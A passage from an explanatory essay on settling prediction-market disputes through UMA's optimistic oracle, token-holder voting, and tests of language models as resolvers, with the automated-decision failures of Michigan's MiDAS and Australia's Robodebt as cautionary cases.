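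Many questions have no data feed to answer them. Polymarket, a prediction market where people bet on events, needs to know who won an election or whether two countries signed a treaty. It uses an oracle run by UMA, a blockchain project. The oracle is called optimistic because it accepts an answer unless someone objects.

1. Someone proposes an answer and deposits a bond, which they lose if the answer is judged wrong.
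2. A challenge period begins, lasting between two hours and two days.
3. If nobody objects, the answer becomes final and the smart contract pays the winners.
4. Anyone who objects also deposits a bond. According to The Defiant, people can challenge a Polymarket outcome twice before it goes to a vote of those who hold UMA's token.

Votes count in proportion to the tokens behind them. Voters commit to their answers secretly and reveal them later, and those who vote for the losing answer lose some tokens. The vote takes 48 to 96 hours.

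Few answers are disputed. Kota reports that about 1.5% of proposals are. Wen, Zhou and Huang (2026), in *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?*, found 558 disputed events among 140,582 on Polymarket, or 0.4%, although some of the events were still open. Polymarket's own figure, reported by the investing platform Webull, is 0.2% of contracts. These figures are not error rates, because an undisputed answer may have been checked by a hundred traders or by nobody.

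Whether anyone checks depends partly on what they could gain. Let *B* be the bond a challenger stands to lose, *R* the reward for a successful challenge, *S* the value of any bet that the challenge would save, and *c* the cost of looking into the question. A challenge is worthwhile if the chance of winning it exceeds:

(*B* + *c*) / (*B* + *R* + *S*)

Suppose a successful challenge earns $250, a failed one loses a $500 bond, and checking the answer costs $20. Someone with no bet needs a 69% chance of winning the challenge to break even, while a trader who would save $10,000 by winning needs only a 4.8% chance. Large bets therefore encourage people to check answers, but they also give losing traders a reason to challenge answers that are probably right.

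The office could copy this arrangement by sending each supplier its recorded renewal date and allowing two weeks for objections. Suppliers would probably object if the date led the office to end a contract too soon. But objections, like complaints, would not reveal recorded dates that are too late, because those earn the supplier another year's fee.

### When the voters have money at stake

In 2025, Polymarket took bets on whether Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, would wear a suit between 22 May and 30 June. Trading exceeded $200 million. Zelenskyy then attended a NATO summit in a dark jacket, shirt and trousers. Wen and colleagues report that some traders considered the outfit a suit, while others objected that it had no tie or was not a matching set. a16z crypto reports that the BBC and the New York Post called it a suit and that the market first resolved to "Yes", but UMA's token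 holders voted to change the result to "No". Traders complained that a few large holders controlled the vote. UMA's co-founder, Hart Lambur, denied that anyone had manipulated it.

The traders disagreed about what counted as a suit. Everyone could see the photographs, so checking the facts more carefully would not have settled the dispute. Similar disagreements have held up two other markets. *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck because nobody can agree* (Dina, 2026) describes a dispute over whether an interim agreement with Iran met the requirement of "permanent" peace. Bloomberg's *Polymarket Is Struggling With a $59 Million Bet About Itself* (2025) covers a dispute over whether Polymarket's own American site had gone live when only a few testers could use it. A person can help most with such questions by defining the terms before anyone bets.

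Sometimes the rules leave no way to record the right answer. *Unravelling the Probabilistic Forest* (2025) gives the example of the 2024 World Blitz Championship in chess, which had two declared winners. Polymarket could mark only one of them as the winner.

Voters also have a reason to choose the answer they expect to win, even if they think it is wrong. *SoK* (2025), a survey of blockchain prediction markets, explains that the truth is usually the easiest answer for voters to agree on. But if a large holder visibly backs a wrong answer early, others may follow to avoid losing tokens. When the survey appeared, the five largest wallets controlled 45.6% of UMA's votes. One trader interviewed for *‘This Isn’t Decentralized,’ Says Polymarket Power User as Zelenskyy’s Suit Controversy Unfolds* admitted he bets on UMA's decisions rather than the underlying facts.

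These incentives make a large majority weaker evidence than it appears. In June 2026, 98.6% of the voting power supported "No" on whether the company Strategy had sold any bitcoin by the end of May, according to The Block's *Polymarket's UMA vote upholds 'No' outcome on Strategy bitcoin sale market despite* (2026). The voters may have been right, but their agreement would be stronger evidence if each had decided independently.

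Many voters have also bet on the markets they judge. The Wall Street Journal linked at least 60% of active UMA voters to Polymarket accounts, according to *Polymarket’s Arbitration Model Faces Conflict-of-Interest Questions* (Chepkova, 2026). It also found that in about one dispute in five, at least one voter had a direct financial stake in the result. Barron's (2026) found voters with active bets in 36 of 50 randomly sampled disputes, and those voters always voted in line with their bets. The gap between the two shares is too large to be chance, so the two analyses probably covered different disputes or linked voters to accounts in different ways.

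Someone who sincerely believes the answer is "No" will bet and vote that way, so voting in line with a bet does not prove dishonesty. But a voter with a bet on the answer is a poor check on it. One voter who admitted to the practice told the Journal that the alternative was "morons with no conflict of interest". He has a point, since people who follow a subject closely enough to judge it often have a stake in it. The office's contract manager may likewise know a contract best because she negotiated it, but be reluctant to find a mistake in it.

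### Language models in place of voters

A language model that settles bets has no bets of its own. In an essay for a16z crypto, the political economist Andrew Hall proposes recording the exact model and its instructions on the blockchain before trading starts, so that nobody can change them later. He argues that the model has to be predictable more than perfect, because traders can allow for its known weaknesses. But Gensyn points out that anyone who knows which questions a model tends to get wrong can also exploit those errors. People who rely on the answer for another purpose, such as an insurance payment, cannot adjust a bet to allow for the error.

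*Empirical Evidence in AI Oracle Development* (Vass, Ward and Zintus-art, 2025) reports an early test by Chainlink Labs, which has a commercial interest in the result. GPT-4o used web pages to answer 1,660 Polymarket questions and got 89.3% right overall, with 99.7% in sports, 85.0% in cryptocurrency and 84.3% in politics. It had trouble with time, such as counting someone's posts during a month or deciding which of two announcements came first. Each market had more than $100,000 in trades, so the press had probably covered these events better than most.

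Kota tested whether several models would do better than one on 1,189 questions from Kalshi, an American exchange whose own staff decide outcomes. All the markets had closed since 1 May 2025, to reduce the chance that the results were in the models' training data. For each question, a search supplied up to ten sources, published no later than a day after the market's resolution date. Three models received the same sources, and each had to answer yes or no and state its confidence.

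| Method | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|
| Best single model (DeepSeek-V3) | 82.42% |
| Majority vote of three models | 82.93% |
| Vote weighted by the models' confidence | 83.43% |
| Vote after the models had debated | 76.11% |

The weighted vote got only about 12 more questions right than the best single model. A majority vote would have been right about 91% of the time if the three models had made independent errors, but their errors were correlated, with coefficients from 0.529 to 0.689. Results also varied by subject, from 92.9% in sports to 66.1% in cryptocurrency and 58.0% for questions about companies.

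Kota attributes the drop in accuracy after debate to confidently wrong models persuading the others, but the paper's own figures suggest that this explains little of it. During the debates, the models changed only 88 of 3,567 answers, 45 from right to wrong and 43 from wrong to right. Each model must therefore have been only about 75 to 76% accurate before it saw the others' arguments, compared with 81 to 82% when it worked alone. Something else about the debate set-up, perhaps its different instructions, seems to have lowered accuracy from the start. Although the experiment is good evidence that this debate did not help, it is weak evidence that debate made the models worse.

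The individual failures resemble the missing amendment. One question was whether the actor Glen Powell would host an episode in the 51st season of *Saturday Night Live*. He did, but none of the ten sources mentioned him, so all three models answered "No". Another question was whether the S&P 500 share index would pass a certain level. The sources contained only old forecasts, and the models treated the lack of a reported result as evidence that the index had not reached it. The models had no option to answer that the evidence was insufficient, whereas UMA's own experimental AI tool can answer "Too Early".

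In a third case, the evidence was present, but all three models misread it in the same way, so comparing their answers would not have revealed the error. The question was whether a budget law would cut at least $800 billion from Medicaid, the American health programme for people on low incomes. The sources gave about $625 billion in cuts and more than $200 billion on top. All three models noted that the total would probably exceed $800 billion, but they answered "No" because no source confirmed that the bill had become law.

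When the models disagreed, their majority was right only 57.82% of the time. Their unanimous answers covered 82% of the questions and were right 88.34% of the time. Accepting unanimous answers only when the models' average confidence was above the median of 0.91 raised accuracy to 97.87%. This rule covered 563 questions, or 47% of the total, and got about 12 wrong. A market that followed it could settle nearly half of its questions without a person and send the rest to human judges. However, Kota chose and tested the rule on the same questions, so a market would need to test it on new ones to find out how well it works.

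The models tested were small or old by the standards of late 2026. The paper's text lists one as GPT-5 Nano, but its tables list GPT-4o, so it is unclear which the test used. Comparable tests of the latest models are hard to find. The latest models would probably misread fewer sources, and one that could run its own searches might have found the Glen Powell episode. But a better model given only the same ten sources would still have lacked the answer.

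Wen and colleagues tested models on harder questions from 259 disputed Polymarket markets. The models could search the web but were told to use only information from before UMA's decision. DeepSeek-V3.1 matched the final outcome in 89.58% of cases, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 88.03%, and GPT-4o in 78.38%.

These figures measure agreement with UMA, so a model that called Zelenskyy's outfit a suit would have been marked wrong. Some of the markets may have closed without a vote, after a second proposal that nobody challenged. The models may also have sometimes used later reports of the outcome. The results suggest that a model could often predict what UMA would decide, but they don't show that its answers would be more accurate than UMA's.

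The models were much worse at predicting, from a market's rules and dates alone, whether someone would dispute the outcome. Half of the 1,098 markets in the test had been disputed, so guessing would have been right 50% of the time. The best model was right 57% of the time and identified only about a third of the disputed markets. Wen and colleagues conclude that disputes arise mainly from later events and conflicting reports. If so, the wording alone is not a reliable way to tell which questions will need a person.

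### How hard should it be to overrule the model?

Gensyn suggests keeping the vote but making it harder to overturn a model's answer. Let ε be the model's error rate and α the share of votes needed to overturn it. When the model is right, an attacker needs α of the votes to change the answer. When it is wrong, the attacker needs only slightly more than 1 − α to stop everyone else from correcting it. Gensyn measures the vulnerability of the system by the larger of two products:

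max{(1 − ε)(1 − α), ε · α}

Each product is the chance that the situation arises multiplied by the share of votes the attacker does not need. Vulnerability is lowest when the threshold α equals 1 − ε. For a model that is wrong 5% of the time, the best threshold is therefore 95%, which gives a vulnerability of 4.75%, compared with 47.5% under a simple majority.

The higher threshold protects right answers but makes wrong ones very hard to correct. At 95%, anyone with more than 5% of the votes can keep a wrong answer in place. If the five largest wallets hold 45.6% between them, at least one holds more than 9%, and its owner could preserve any model error they profited from. The calculation also assumes that nobody can influence the model's answer, which would be false if someone could tamper with its sources.

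### Speed, cost and repeated errors

Leaving people out mainly saves time and money. UMA's AI tool costs about half a cent per answer, according to Kota, while settling a disputed question by vote can take four days. The tool's accuracy is much less certain than its cost, because the paper gives it as about 90% in one place and 78% in another. Human judges are also struggling with the number of disputes. Polymarket had more than 1,150 in the first months of 2026, more than in all of 2025, according to Chepkova.

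A model can also be more consistent than a panel of people. In Wen and colleagues' test, Qwen Max gave the same answer in all three runs for 96% of the markets. Consistency is valuable when two people in the same position should get the same decision, but it means a mistake can affect everyone in that position.

An average error rate does not show this risk. Suppose the office's clerks record 10,000 dates a year, each with an independent 1% chance of error. They will nearly always get between about 80 and 120 wrong. A machine might instead get every date right in 99 years out of 100, but get all 10,000 wrong in the remaining year because of a faulty update. It also averages 100 wrong dates a year, but its one bad year could ruin the office.

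The damage depends on how long the error lasts and whether anyone can undo it. Gensyn recounts that in 2019 a Chainlink operator supplied a wrong exchange rate for the South Korean won because of a fault in its own data source. Traders exploited the error, but their trades could be reversed. The office can delete a wrong date from its calendar in seconds, but it may be unable to revive a contract the program has ended. A delay between writing a termination notice and sending it would give people time to object, as the challenge period does. A limit of ten notices a day would keep a faulty update from ending hundreds of contracts overnight.

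### Michigan's automated fraud findings

In October 2013, Michigan's unemployment agency began using a system called MiDAS, which compared people's benefit claims with their employers' reports. When the records differed, it could send the person a questionnaire. Someone who did not reply within about ten days could be found guilty of fraud without any staff member looking at the case. Many people never saw the questionnaire because it went to an online account they no longer used. The penalty could be four times the disputed benefits, plus interest, and the state collected it from wages and tax refunds.

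The agency stopped making fully automatic fraud findings in 2015. It then reviewed 62,784 findings from the previous two years and announced the results in August 2017.

| How the agency had decided | Fraud findings | Share found to be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| MiDAS alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| MiDAS with some human involvement | 22,589 | 44% |

About 44,000 findings, or 70%, were wrong. The state had refunded about $21 million before it agreed in 2022 to pay another $20 million to settle a lawsuit.

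The difference between the two rows roughly shows how much harm the lack of review caused. If people had taken part in every case and 44% of all findings had been wrong, there would have been about 27,600 wrong findings, 16,500 fewer than there actually were. This estimate assumes the two groups contained similar cases, which may not be true.

The other 27,600 suggest that the rules were bad too. MiDAS sometimes averaged a worker's pay over all the weeks in a three-month period, so a person who worked for the first six weeks, lost the job and then claimed benefits could appear to have earned wages while unemployed. The system also treated mismatches as deliberate when an honest mistake or an employer's error could explain them. A reviewer who looked only at the mismatch would have had little reason to overrule the system.

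### Australia's Robodebt

The Australian government used similar averaging on a much larger scale. Between 2015 and 2019, its Robodebt scheme compared the income people had reported while receiving benefits with their annual income in tax records. When the two differed and the person did not supply other evidence, the scheme divided the annual income evenly among the 26 fortnights of the year.

Suppose a student earned A$26,000 in the first half of a year, then lost her job and received benefits in the second half. Averaging her income over the year gives A$1,000 a fortnight, so she appears to have earned that much each fortnight while she was on benefits, when she earned nothing. To clear herself, she might have to find payslips from several years earlier.

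The Federal Court of Australia found in 2021 that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people and had collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. By then the government had agreed to refund the money and cancel the remaining debts. It also paid A$112 million in compensation, and in 2025 agreed to pay another A$475 million. There is no error rate to compare with Michigan's, because the debts were unlawful on the ground that averaging could not prove them, and some people may have owed something.

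A royal commission, Australia's most formal kind of public inquiry, called the scheme "neither fair nor legal" in 2023. It found that government lawyers had warned about averaging in 2014, before the scheme began. The law required officials to use a person's actual earnings in each fortnight. A clerk who checked every calculation but had to accept the average would have caught arithmetic errors but still approved almost all of the false debts.

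Removing people made the harm from Robodebt worse. Staff had averaged people's income before the scheme, but they could also ask employers for pay records, and Robodebt left that work to the person accused. Investigating each case had also limited how many people a bad rule could affect. The department had previously investigated about 20,000 mismatches a year, and at its peak the scheme sent about 20,000 letters a week.

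In both places, the government treated silence as agreement, much as an optimistic oracle does. But the agencies had no bond to lose if they were wrong, and the people they accused often did not know about the claim or lacked the records to challenge it.

Some people challenged their debts successfully. Members of the tribunal that heard Australian welfare appeals repeatedly rejected averaging as proof of a debt. The department accepted those decisions in the individual cases but kept using the method on everyone else. So if a supplier shows the office that one renewal date is wrong, the office should correct it and check every other date the machine worked out the same way.
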